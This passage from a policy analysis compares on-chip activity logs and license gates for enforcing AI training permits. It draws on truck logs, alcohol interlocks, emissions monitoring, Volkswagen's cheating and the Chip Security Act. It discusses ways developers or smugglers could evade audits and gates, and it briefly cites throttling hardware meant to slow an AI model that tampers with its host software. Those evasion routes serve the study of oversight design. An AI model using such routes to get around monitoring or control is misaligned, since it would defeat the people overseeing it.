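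Chipmakers have more experience signing code and already run the necessary equipment. But Petrie argues that they should probably not decide who gets licenses, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. They would also be refusing their own customers. Petrie says they could possibly deliver approved licenses from their existing servers, which they can do without the license key.

Keeping the license-signing key from the chipmaker only partly protects the firmware gate, because the chipmaker can still sign firmware that trusts a different key. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring an outside body to sign the firmware too, but the chips would have to check for that second signature.

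Sharing custody of the signing key among several parties is the strongest protection against theft and secret licenses. In a domestic system, the five custodians might be the regulator, a court, a national cybersecurity agency, an audit firm and a university, and any three could sign together. They should check the number of chips and the total allowance against the permits before they approve a batch. If they approved every batch from the regulator's computer without checking it, an intruder who controlled that computer could obtain licenses just as DigiNotar's intruders obtained certificates.

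This arrangement would not stop a regulator from unfairly withholding licenses, because custodians would normally act only on its request. Petrie and colleagues consider a different rule for international use, under which a license from any one of several governments is enough. No government could then disable another's chips on its own, but a thief would need only one government's key. If every government had to sign, any one of them could disable the others' chips by refusing. A domestic law could deal with unfair refusals more safely by letting a court order the custodians to sign, while still requiring three of them to do so.

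Activity logs need fewer new institutions than license gates do. The chipmaker would keep the root and firmware keys it already uses, and the regulator would keep its own copy of the device public keys. An auditor needs only public keys to check signed records. Control of the chipmaker's keys should still be shared, because whoever held them could fabricate evidence against an honest developer or hide a dishonest one's training run.

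## Whether a gate suits developers who mostly obey the law

A license gate is most valuable against people who would train without permission despite fines, inspections or court orders. Such people exist, but few leaders of the largest American AI companies are among them.

### Three kinds of adversary

CNAS examines on-chip controls in three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial, and argues that the necessary defenses depend on the setting. It uses "adversary" as computer security specialists do, for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, so a company evading a regulation counts as one even if it has no hostile aims.

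Under a permit rule, users in a minimally adversarial setting might file late or exploit a loophole, but they would not tamper with the hardware. In a covertly adversarial setting, they would cheat if they could hide it. In an openly adversarial setting, they would not care whether the authority found out, because it couldn't reach them. The placements below are an inference from this reading.

| Group | Nearest setting | What a log adds | What a gate adds |
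|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier developer in normal times | Minimally adversarial | Evidence that the developer kept to its permit | Little, since the developer would apply anyway |
| The same developer under strong pressure to cheat | Covertly adversarial | Evidence, if tampering leaves traces | Prevention, if the gate withstands secret attacks |
| Cloud customer | Minimally or covertly adversarial | A check on the customer's account | Little, since the cloud company can refuse service |
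| Holder of diverted chips | Openly adversarial | Almost nothing | Prevention, until someone breaks the gate |

Cloud customers have no physical access to the chips, so the cloud company can already achieve much of what a gate would by ending the contract. Governments have begun to use this control over access. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centers. A customer can still hide behind a shell company or split its work among several suppliers. Identity checks and shared records would help more against this than a gate in each chip, because the gate can detect only that a licensed chip is doing paid work.

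By contrast, no auditor will visit to read the logs on diverted chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor. They then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, and 10,000 of the example chips could reach 10^26 operations in 289 days. A gate could stop such a training run, but it would have to withstand an owner with unlimited physical access and no need to hide tampering.

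### Why logs suit today's frontier developers

A domestic regulator would oversee a small, visible group of developers. The median forecast described earlier implies 17 new models above 10^26 operations worldwide in 2026, from fewer companies. From January 2027, the largest of these companies will have to tell New York and Illinois who owns them and whom to contact. An auditor could examine every declared run rather than a sample, and could learn each company's clusters well enough to notice something odd.

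These developers also have much to lose. Unlike a shell company in a smuggling network, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster has buildings and a large power supply that it cannot move quickly, and bank accounts that a court can freeze. Investors and business customers would react badly to evidence of secret training, and so might the developer's own engineers, many of whom would have to know about a run of that size. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law.

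CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. This weakness matters less in a domestic data center, where inspectors can look for signs of tampering.

A gate would also impose its lockouts on everyone in order to stop very few. Suppose ten developers own 100,000 chips each, and a licensing failure idles every cluster for one day a year. At the rental price used earlier, that costs $66 million a year. The cost for each attempt that the gate confronts depends on how often developers try to train without a permit:

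| Yearly chance that a given developer tries | Attempts expected per year | Lockout cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | $6.6 billion |
| 1% | 0.1 | $660 million |
| 10% | 1 | $66 million |

If a log would have deterred half the attempts anyway, the gate's cost per additional attempt stopped doubles. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth even $6.6 billion, so the table doesn't settle whether a gate is worthwhile, but it shows how much the answer depends on a rate that nobody has measured.

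### What could make developers less obedient

Competition can change what a company is prepared to do. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

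This change to a voluntary policy broke no law, but it is evidence that a company which had publicly committed to caution found the commitment too hard to keep alone. A legal permit would ease part of the pressure because it would bind competitors too. Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks also shows that competition doesn't always prevent a delay. But a developer that had waited for a permit while its rivals trained would have a motive to cheat that it lacks today, and the deterrence calculation suggests that a fine might not outweigh that motive.

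Developers may therefore want a gate because it restrains their competitors. An honest company that expects everyone else's chips to block unpermitted runs can wait for its own permit with less anxiety. A log could give similar reassurance if auditors published their findings within days, but not if they published them a year later.

**Insiders** may break the law even when their company intends to obey it. Someone who secretly diverted 1% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's, estimated earlier at 1.7 million H100s, would have 17,000 chips and would need about 170 days to reach 10^26 operations. The company would probably notice. With 0.1% of the fleet, or 1,700 chips, a full run would take nearly five years, but 2 × 10^24 operations of further training on a model just under the threshold would take only 34 days.

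Of the gates described earlier, only the kind that licenses particular runs might prevent this, provided the insider can't approve the paperwork. A log helps if someone outside the insider's team reads it, and the company itself has strong reasons to read it.

Chips also change owners, because old ones keep much of their value and a developer replacing its cluster can sell them. The buyers may operate in a very different setting. A regulator that chose logging hardware because it trusted the first owner would have no way to stop a later owner from training without a permit. Registers can record each sale, but shell companies can hide who really owns the chips.

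New hardware could take almost eight years to come into use, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and the group of developers might change in that time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $190 million today would cost $24 million six years from now, which many more companies, and some criminal groups, could afford. CNAS proposes installing the security features early and leaving them unused until a threat justifies them. That gives a government time, but chip owners would have to trust it not to activate the features for a lesser reason.

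### Truck logs and alcohol interlocks

Road safety is a fairly direct comparison, because American authorities use a log for truck drivers in general and a gate for people convicted of drunk driving.

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Since December 18, 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. The device doesn't stop the truck when the driver reaches the limit. Inspectors read the record at the roadside and can order the driver to rest.

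Compliance with the hours rule improved quickly. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, 1.31% of driver inspections found at least one hours violation in May 2017, compared with 0.64% in May 2018, a month after strict enforcement began. This compares only two months, so other changes could have contributed.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller used a stronger design in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021). Most of the largest trucking companies had installed logging devices before the law required it, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared smaller carriers with these companies, using federal inspection and crash records. The smaller carriers broke the hours rules less often, but their accidents did not fall. The agency had forecast 1,844 fewer crashes a year. Drivers for the smaller carriers were also cited more often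 for unsafe driving such as speeding, presumably because they were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

The log therefore worked for what it measured but did not achieve its purpose. A developer subject to a compute threshold could adjust in similar ways, by training a model to just below the limit or by spending more compute on each answer instead of on training. Neither would appear in the log as a violation or trigger a gate set at the same threshold.

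An alcohol ignition interlock tests the driver's breath and prevents the engine from starting if it detects too much alcohol. Kenneth Beck and colleagues (1999) tested the device in a randomized trial in Maryland with 1,387 drivers who had several alcohol offenses and were eligible to get their licenses back. For a year, some could drive only with an interlock, while the others went through the usual treatment program. During that year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed an alcohol-related traffic violation, compared with 6.7% of the others.

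A Cochrane review found no benefit from this trial's one-year restriction after the devices were removed. A second Maryland trial, by William Rauch and colleagues (2011), involved 1,927 repeat offenders and kept the restriction for two years. Violations in the interlock group were 36% lower during the restriction and 26% lower in the two years afterwards. A longer restriction may therefore change habits, though the interlock worked best while it was in the car.

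Interlocks are much more useful when the authorities fit them to drivers who are likely to reoffend. In the first trial, about 23 drivers had to use one for a year to prevent one driver from reoffending. If the device reduced violations by the same proportion among drivers with a yearly violation rate of 0.5%, about 310 would have to use one for a year to get the same result. All 310 would have to put up with the breath tests and false alarms.

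Legislators sometimes impose gates on everyone, not only on offenders. In 2021 Congress ordered the road safety regulator to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The regulator missed its November 2024 deadline. Congress evidently thought the number of deaths could justify a gate for everyone, and some people would argue the same about AI. But Congress also wanted the system to work passively, so that sober drivers wouldn't have to do anything.

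### Power-plant monitors and Volkswagen

The US Acid Rain Program is a better match for frontier developers, since it regulates large companies with expensive, immovable equipment. It began in 1995 with 110 power plants and expanded to more than 2,000 generating units in 2000. Each unit needs a tradable allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. Monitors in the smokestacks take readings throughout the day, and the company reports hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter. The program relies on logs and penalties rather than a gate, since a plant that exceeds its allowances can keep running.

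Compliance has been close to 100%. Sulfur dioxide emissions from the plants in the program fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 5.7 million in 2009. The monitors contributed to this reduction by making the program's emissions cap enforceable, but low-sulfur coal also became cheaper to transport, and later rules added pressure to cut emissions.

The penalty was also simple. A company paid $2,000, adjusted for inflation, for each excess ton and gave up an allowance from the following year. Allowances mostly sold for $100 to $200 in the 1990s, so breaking the rule cost at least ten times as much as obeying it. But the expected gain from training an AI model without a permit could be far larger than any comparable fine.

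The program's rule for missing data would be worth copying. When a monitor fails, the agency doesn't treat the gap as zero emissions. The company has to fill it with an estimate that becomes less favorable as failures become more frequent:

| Share of the time that the monitor has worked | Figure the company must report for a long gap |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | At least the 90th percentile of recent hourly readings |
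| 90–95% | At least the 95th percentile |
| 80–90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the unit could produce |

A permit rule could treat missing chip records in the same way. Short gaps would count as average use, while a developer with frequent gaps would have to count them as training at full speed. One missing day for 100,000 of the example chips would then add 3.5 × 10^24 operations to its total. The developer would have a reason to repair the log quickly, but its chips would keep working.

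Volkswagen shows what can happen when a regulated company controls the evidence. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only during official emissions tests, which it detected from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide by the time American regulators announced the violation in September 2015.

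The main reasons for trusting frontier developers also applied to Volkswagen, yet they did not deter the people responsible for its emissions scandal. Volkswagen was one of the largest companies in the world, its regulators knew where to find it, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion.

Prior approval didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating. American law forbids selling a new car model without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, and Volkswagen obtained its certificates with false test results. A license gate would have the same weakness if the regulator approved a training run based on a false declaration. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence that exposed Volkswagen by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

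The power plants had monitors too, and plant staff operated them. But those monitors measured the real exhaust in daily operation, and the program required regular tests against independent measurements. Volkswagen's test took place at a predictable time, under conditions its software could recognize. These differences are a reason to design an activity log with random snapshots, firmware that the developer can't alter, and an occasional outside measurement, such as the building's power use.

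### How far these cases apply to a few AI companies

| Case | Closest chip design | Who was covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic truck logs | Activity log | Ordinary drivers and carriers | Fewer hours violations, no fall in accidents |
| Alcohol interlocks | License gate | Repeat offenders | 64% fewer violations in the first trial, while fitted |
| Acid Rain Program | Activity log | Large power companies | Nearly full compliance |
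| Volkswagen | Approval based on a predictable test | Large carmaker | Years of undetected cheating |

The lesson about measurement applies best to AI chips. Automatic records improve compliance with limits on what they measure if someone inspects them often and acts on the results. They also encourage people to shift the undesirable behavior to places the records don't cover. The interlock trials support using gates on people who have already broken the rules, so a permit law could impose a gate on a developer after a serious violation. The developer's chips would need to have the gate built in already, or the developer would need a firmware version to install.

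The success rates of truck inspections and interlocks don't carry over to training permits. Those programs deal with many small violations, so cutting them by half is a clear success even though thousands remain. In the first interlock trial, 17 drivers in the interlock group still committed a violation within the year. With a dangerous enough AI model, a single violation could cause all the harm that the permits are meant to prevent. If one developer in ten trained such a model, the permit regime would have failed even though the other nine obeyed.

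A regulator overseeing ten developers would also learn little from experience. If each developer had a 2% chance of training illegally in any year, there would still be a 36% chance of five years without a single violation, or 61% if each had a 1% chance. A clean record would be compatible with either rate, and it might also mean that the log had missed a violation. Regulators would need to test detection directly, for example by having a willing developer stage an undeclared run without telling the auditors. CNAS recommends related tests for the hardware, using teams that deliberately attack it and a public prize for finding flaws.

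Because there are so few frontier developers, an auditor could also follow every one of them throughout the year. Roadside inspectors see only a fraction of truck journeys, so logs should be more effective for AI than for trucks. Having few developers also makes a gate easier to operate, since officials would know each applicant and could respond quickly to a lockout.

On this evidence, a gate seems a poor fit for developers who would apply for permits anyway, but a log seems a good fit as long as they can't control what it records. The main reason for doubt is Volkswagen's emissions cheating, combined with the possibility that a single unpermitted run would be disastrous.

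### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been dealing with a much less law-abiding group, the smugglers of exported chips. Its main response, the Chip Security Act, calls for a way to locate chips but not for a way to disable them.

In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper license under the export controls. The second measure would have been a license gate, though aimed at the chip's owner and location rather than at training.

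The US Senate's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in May 2025, required only location verification, within 180 days of becoming law. It also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to verify workloads, which could have supported an activity log, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have supported a gate.

A later version of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), added a clause stating that the act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links the vote to charges that three people conspired to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

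The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, sets out the scheme in detail. Within a year of the law taking effect, exported data-center AI chips would need a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose among several methods:

- **Audits.** Inspectors would visit the approved site or count the chips there.
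- **Attestations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another trusted body would confirm that it could account for every chip. These would be statements by a company, not by the chip.
- **Pings.** A chip would exchange signals with a server at a known place, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was.

If a check failed, the rules could require a report to the Commerce Department after a reasonable time for repairs, but the chip would keep working. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, which is much of what an auditor of training logs would need. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

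The June text keeps the clause on kill switches and geofencing and omits the two studies. Under that clause, the act doesn't require such controls, but it doesn't forbid them either. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The act doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so it would provide neither a gate nor a log for American developers.

Critics have found the scheme too weak for its purpose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before a visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies equally to scheduled audits of training logs. The deadlines are also long, since under the June text stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment.

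In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Besides requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, the company has since announced checks at customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

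The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. Eastland, who reported the agreement for Bloomberg, cites people familiar with the talks who said the act had changed very little. The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which matches the June version, though lawmakers had circulated revised wording in November.

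Even against smugglers, Congress was preparing to require evidence rather than a way to disable chips. That choice reflects what legislators and chip makers would accept (Nvidia, for example, objected to kill switches), and is weak evidence of which design would work better. A missed ping would reveal that something is wrong with a diverted chip, but its new owner could still use it to train models.

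Foster wants to close that gap with a stricter bill, which he plans to introduce in 2027, when his party will control both chambers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the requirement would cover only exported chips or also those in American data centers, which it would have to cover to enforce a permit rule.

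## Choosing and combining gates and logs for a permit rule

In 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher in compute governance, recommended planning controls on AI chips by starting with the threat, then deciding what assurance to seek against it, and choosing the mechanism last.

An assurance is a statement that the regulator wants to rely on. Assuring that "no run will pass 10^26 operations without permission" requires a license gate, but an activity log is enough to assure that "the regulator will learn of any such run within 30 days." The assurance should also specify which chips it covers and what chance of failure is acceptable, since neither mechanism covers unregistered chips or works every time.

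Controls that look alike can serve very different purposes. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. It is meant to provide assurance that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden user, which inspections or location checks can do. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that no software can reach, so that an AI model can be slowed down at any moment even if it can tamper with the software of the computer it runs on. Neither mechanism would show a regulator whether a developer has a training permit.

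### Six questions in sequence

Once the regulator has described the threat, six questions lead from there to a mechanism:

1. When would the harm occur? If it would follow the model's release, a log is enough as long as the regulator can block the release. If it could come earlier, the speed of the audit becomes important.
2. How soon would an audit find a breach? A log can still prevent the harm if the regulator has time to detect the run, order a stop and see the order obeyed. Otherwise it can only deter.
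3. Can the state punish the offender? Deterrence requires someone within reach of the courts and a penalty larger than the expected gain. Without both, the regulator needs a gate or must keep the chips away from that user.
4. Can the hardware recognize a large run reliably? If it can, a gate can leave other work alone. If it can't, the gate has to license all use of the chip. A log tolerates more mistakes because an auditor can correct them.
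5. What does a wrongful stop cost? The regulator should compare the expected losses from lockouts with the harm that only a gate would prevent.
6. Who can be trusted with the signing key? If the answer is nobody, not even several custodians together, the regulator shouldn't build a gate that depends on one.

The regulator can use the answers about harm, audits and punishment to decide whether it needs a gate, and the answers about recognition, wrongful stops and the key to decide whether a gate would be workable. If it needs a gate but can't make one work, it has to keep that user from getting the chips or accept the risk.

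The comparison of losses can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the yearly chance of an attempt that a gate would stop and a log would not, H the harm from such an attempt, and L the yearly loss from lockouts. A gate is worth its lockouts if

q × H > L

Losing one day a year on 100,000 chips costs a laboratory $6.6 million at the rent used earlier. If q is 0.05%, the gate is worth that cost only if the harm would exceed about $13 billion. An ordinary accident would rarely do that much harm, but a catastrophe easily could, so the result depends heavily on which threat the regulator started with.

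Those who distrust the key holder may still accept some forms of prevention. Petrie and colleagues distinguish licenses, which an authority can refuse to one company, from rules that apply to every chip alike. With a fixed limit on operations, an authority would find it harder to single out a critic or a rival, but it could not exempt a developer with a permit.

### A log with an inactive gate

In this design, chips keep logs from the start and contain a license check that allows all work until an authority activates it. The design follows CNAS's advice to install security features early, so that the regulator could respond to a serious breach without waiting for owners to replace their chips.

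Critics argue that installing the check creates a danger even if no one switches it on. Nvidia warns that a built-in control is a gift to hackers. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, makes a similar objection even to location tracking. The blog struct (2024) compares hardware governance to digital rights management, which restricts what buyers can do with films and software they have paid for.

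CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill but overstates its limits, claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches when it merely doesn't require them. CAIS Action Fund also says it doesn't want kill switches in chips, so its defense of tracking doesn't support an inactive gate.

Much of the dispute is over who can activate the gate and whether the owner can refuse. If activation requires a firmware update that owners can decline, a developer planning an unpermitted run would decline it, and the gate would restrain only developers who comply willingly. If chips stop working without regular updates, the authority can activate the gate against the owner's will, but the update requirement is then itself a gate, as in FlexHEG.

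Hardware could not easily guarantee that nobody will misuse the updates. Petrie and colleagues explain that the chip would need a precise language for rules, definitions in that language of concepts such as "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change. They add that those with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves. By contrast, they argue that chips configured only for verification would give states no new coercive power.

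An inactive gate therefore has some of the risks of an active one. Expired licenses can't stop lawful owners' chips while the gate is off, but a hidden flaw or a stolen activation key still could. A regulator could require a technician to activate each chip's gate on site, so that nobody could use the official activation procedure to shut down many chips remotely. At five minutes per chip, 50 technicians would need about a month to activate the gates on 100,000 chips.

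Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary version, the binding commitment. The owner places its own chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot remove it early, and can prove to others that it is in force. A permit could require such a commitment for the length of a training run. This would keep a permitted developer within the permit's limits, but it wouldn't affect a developer that never applied for one.

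### Provisional allowances and gates for selected owners

A provisional allowance lets any run start, but the chips stop it at a set number of operations unless a license has arrived by then. If the allowance were 5 × 10^25 operations, half the legal threshold, 100,000 of the example chips could run for about two weeks before needing a license. Runs smaller than the allowance would never need one, and a short delay in processing the application would not interrupt a larger run.

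The hardware must distinguish a new run from the continuation of an old one, or a developer could collect one allowance after another. That requires an operation count that stays with the weights, and such a count still exists only as a design. Officials might also find it hard to refuse permission to continue when the allowance ran out, because the developer would already have spent about $95 million on computing. An allowance of 10^25 operations would reduce that sum to $19 million but leave officials less than three days to decide.

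Another compromise is to put gates only on exported chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, proposes a way to reward manufacturers for doing this. Burga wrote it as an amendment to a US export rule that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a license. The government has since moved to rescind that rule. In less trusted destinations, Burga would lower the limit to 200 chips unless the chips had certified security features such as location checks or renewable licenses. A smuggler using shell companies, which are cheap to set up, would need 59 of them to collect 100,000 chips in a year under the higher limit and 500 under the lower one.

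One weakness is that smugglers would prefer domestic chips, which would have no gate. Another is that buyers may look elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions push activity into less supervised places unless people have a lawful alternative, such as subsidized, monitored cloud services. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

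A regulator could also reserve gates for developers that have already broken the permit rules. This would spare everyone else the lockouts, but it could not prevent a first offense. An offender could evade the gates by renting chips or continuing under a new company name, so the order imposing them would have to cover its owners and managers as well as the chips it already has.

### Slowdowns and enforcement by cloud companies

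Ma and Forzani tested a way to slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, they restricted parts of the chip's memory system, for example by making less of its cache (a small, fast memory) available. Performance fell by as much as 80% when only an eighth of the restricted resource remained. The circuits would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which each store one bit, so they would take up negligible chip area.

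An 80% slowdown would extend a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips from 29 days to 145. The slowdown would not enforce a threshold on its own, but it would give auditors and courts almost four more months to act. With a million slowed chips, the same run would still finish in about two weeks.

The results also suggest that a slowdown could be selective. Reducing the cache greatly slowed the processing of users' prompts but hardly affected the writing of answers, while delaying access to the cache did the opposite. Training, like prompt processing, handles many tokens at once, so a smaller cache might slow training while leaving part of a company's service usable. This is a guess, because Ma and Forzani's tests used inference. Customers who send long documents would still notice the slowdown.

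Cloud companies could enforce a permit rule without new chips. A law could require them to ask customers to show a permit before using more than a set amount of computing. This would not cover developers that own their chips. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to cut off a large customer, especially one in which they have invested, and some of the largest cloud companies train frontier models themselves. Outside auditors would therefore need to check the cloud companies.

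Congress is also considering controls on remote access. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders have agreed to attach another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the defense package, and that it includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

### A known laboratory's declared run

Suppose a known laboratory applies for a permit to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 of the example chips. The run will take 87 days and use about $570 million of computing time. The laboratory isn't hiding, so the threat is that it will exceed its limit, ignore the permit's conditions or train a second model on the side. The regulator wants to learn of any breach before the laboratory uses or releases the model.

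If the chips report hashes immediately, a stop order might take effect two weeks after a breach, as in the earlier example. By then, a laboratory that ran past its limit would have performed another 4.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeding its permit by 16%. The regulator could set the limit a little lower to allow for this. Because the laboratory is within the courts' jurisdiction and the declaration identifies the run, the auditor mainly has to look for undeclared work on the laboratory's other chips. With FlexHEG hardware, the laboratory could provide signed records of all its work and idle time that add up to the full capacity of its chips. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

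A log with legally required pauses for testing is the better choice here. If the regulator expected irreparable harm during training, or if the laboratory used a much larger cluster, the regulator should instead require a binding commitment that stops the chips at each test and at the permitted total. A cluster of a million chips, for example, would finish the run in less than nine days, before the stop order could take effect. If the regulator also feared a secret second run, it would need a gate on the laboratory's remaining chips.

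### A cluster exported to a country with a high risk of diversion

Now suppose a young company orders 20,000 chips for a data center in a country that smugglers use as a transit point. Asianet Newsable reports that in November 2025 US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The regulator worries that the chips will be diverted and that their new owner will train a model without a permit. It wants assurance that the diverted cluster cannot complete a run above the threshold, which would take 145 days on these chips.

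A log is of little use once the chips and their buyer have disappeared. A gate is easier to design than in the laboratory's case, because it is meant to stop every use by the wrong owner and so doesn't have to recognize training. The authority can therefore license whole chips and renew the licenses only while inspections or location checks show that the cluster is still in place.

The licenses can also last longer. In 30 days, 20,000 chips can perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Monthly licenses would therefore prevent a full run and still give a lawful owner plenty of time to repair a failed connection. But a smuggler who diverted five such clusters just after their renewals could combine them and reach the threshold within the month. If the gate mistakenly idled the cluster for one day a year, the cost would be about $1.3 million. With a q of 2.5%, the gate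 would be worth its cost if the harm it prevented exceeded roughly $53 million, far less than the amount required for the laboratory.

The decision depends on how well the gate resists physical attack. Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per chip, so the cluster of 20,000 chips is worth $500 million. A smuggler who could unlock each chip for $1,000 would spend only $20 million to unlock them all. Burga's draft rule therefore requires security features that are costly to remove, for example because the cost rises with the number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open challenge. If the manufacturer can't show that its gate would resist physical attack, the regulator should refuse the export. Burga advises against exporting even secured chips to adversaries such as China and Russia.

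The importing country may also object to license gates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. A lawful buyer might therefore ask that a second authority, perhaps in its own country, also be able to issue licenses, but smugglers could then try to bribe officials at either authority.

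### An unknown customer renting chips from several clouds

In the third case, a newly registered company rents 5,000 chips from each of four cloud companies and uses all 20,000 for a single training run. None of the four sees anything unusual, since 5,000 chips alone would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations. All 20,000 will reach that total in 145 days. The regulator wants to learn of the combined run in time to stop it.

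Shared reporting would help more than a gate, because the cloud companies can stop the work themselves even if the customer cannot be punished. Suppose each cloud company must report any customer that uses a tenth of the threshold, or 10^25 operations. All four reports would arrive on day 58, when the run had reached 40% of the threshold. If the regulator linked the reports, it would have another 87 days to act before the run reached the full threshold.

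A customer that divided the work equally among 11 cloud companies could reach the threshold without triggering a report. With a reporting level of 1%, it would need more than 100 companies. But 1% of the threshold costs only about $1.9 million at the rent used earlier, so the reports would also include many lawful customers. The regulator could collect the totals automatically and examine only those that add up to a large run under one owner.

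The answer depends on whether the companies can identify that owner. If the customer uses a different false identity at each company, the totals stay separate, and the regulator would need hardware that carries the operation count from one cloud to the next along with the weights. A customer could also choose clouds abroad that don't report. The regulator would then have to use export controls to make chip sales to those clouds conditional on reporting.

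### Clauses for a permit rule

Every version of the rule should state whether fine-tuning and abandoned reinforcement-learning attempts count towards the threshold, when separate runs belong to one model, and who is responsible when several companies provide the chips. It should also make undeclared training an offense even before it reaches the threshold.

A permit rule could adapt some clauses from existing bills. House Rules Committee (2025) published a version of the Chip Security Act that required location checks to use technology "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A permit rule that copied this wording would have to specify who decides what is feasible because, according to Foster, Nvidia privately gave a different answer on chip tracking than its industry association gave publicly.

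Burga would make chip companies prove that their security features work, through independent tests and rewards for finding flaws. His draft requires exporters to report any successful tampering immediately and lets the government revoke a chip model's certificate. *International Security Applications* proposes that officials also examine chips from the factory. If they picked one chip in every thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and a more than 99.99% chance if 10,000 were compromised, although they would still have to find the flaw.

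The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, offers a model for rewarding informants. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, and credible reports would trigger a formal investigation within 60 days. For the €1.5 billion fine in the earlier example, the reward would be at least €150 million, which might tempt an engineer to report a secret run. But 60 days is too long for a training permit, because 100,000 chips could perform twice the threshold amount of computation in that time. An investigation should begin within a few days.

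The remaining clauses depend on the design:

| Design | Clauses it needs |
|---|---|
| Activity log | Random snapshots and unannounced inspections; a deadline for matching records to declared runs; rules for missing records; auditors' duty of confidentiality; power to order a stop or the deletion of a model |
| License gate | Custody of the signing key; a record of licenses issued; license length according to cluster size; permitted grounds for refusal; emergency licenses; quick appeals and compensation |
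| Inactive gate | Who may activate it and on what evidence; notice to owners; an end date for each activation; limits on compulsory updates |
| Provisional allowance | Its size; one allowance per model, including later training; a statement that starting a run gives no right to finish it |
| Gates for selected owners | Which countries or offenses qualify; how long the gate stays on; what happens when the chips are sold |
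| Slowdown | The reduced speed; which services are exempt; how soon full speed returns after a license arrives |
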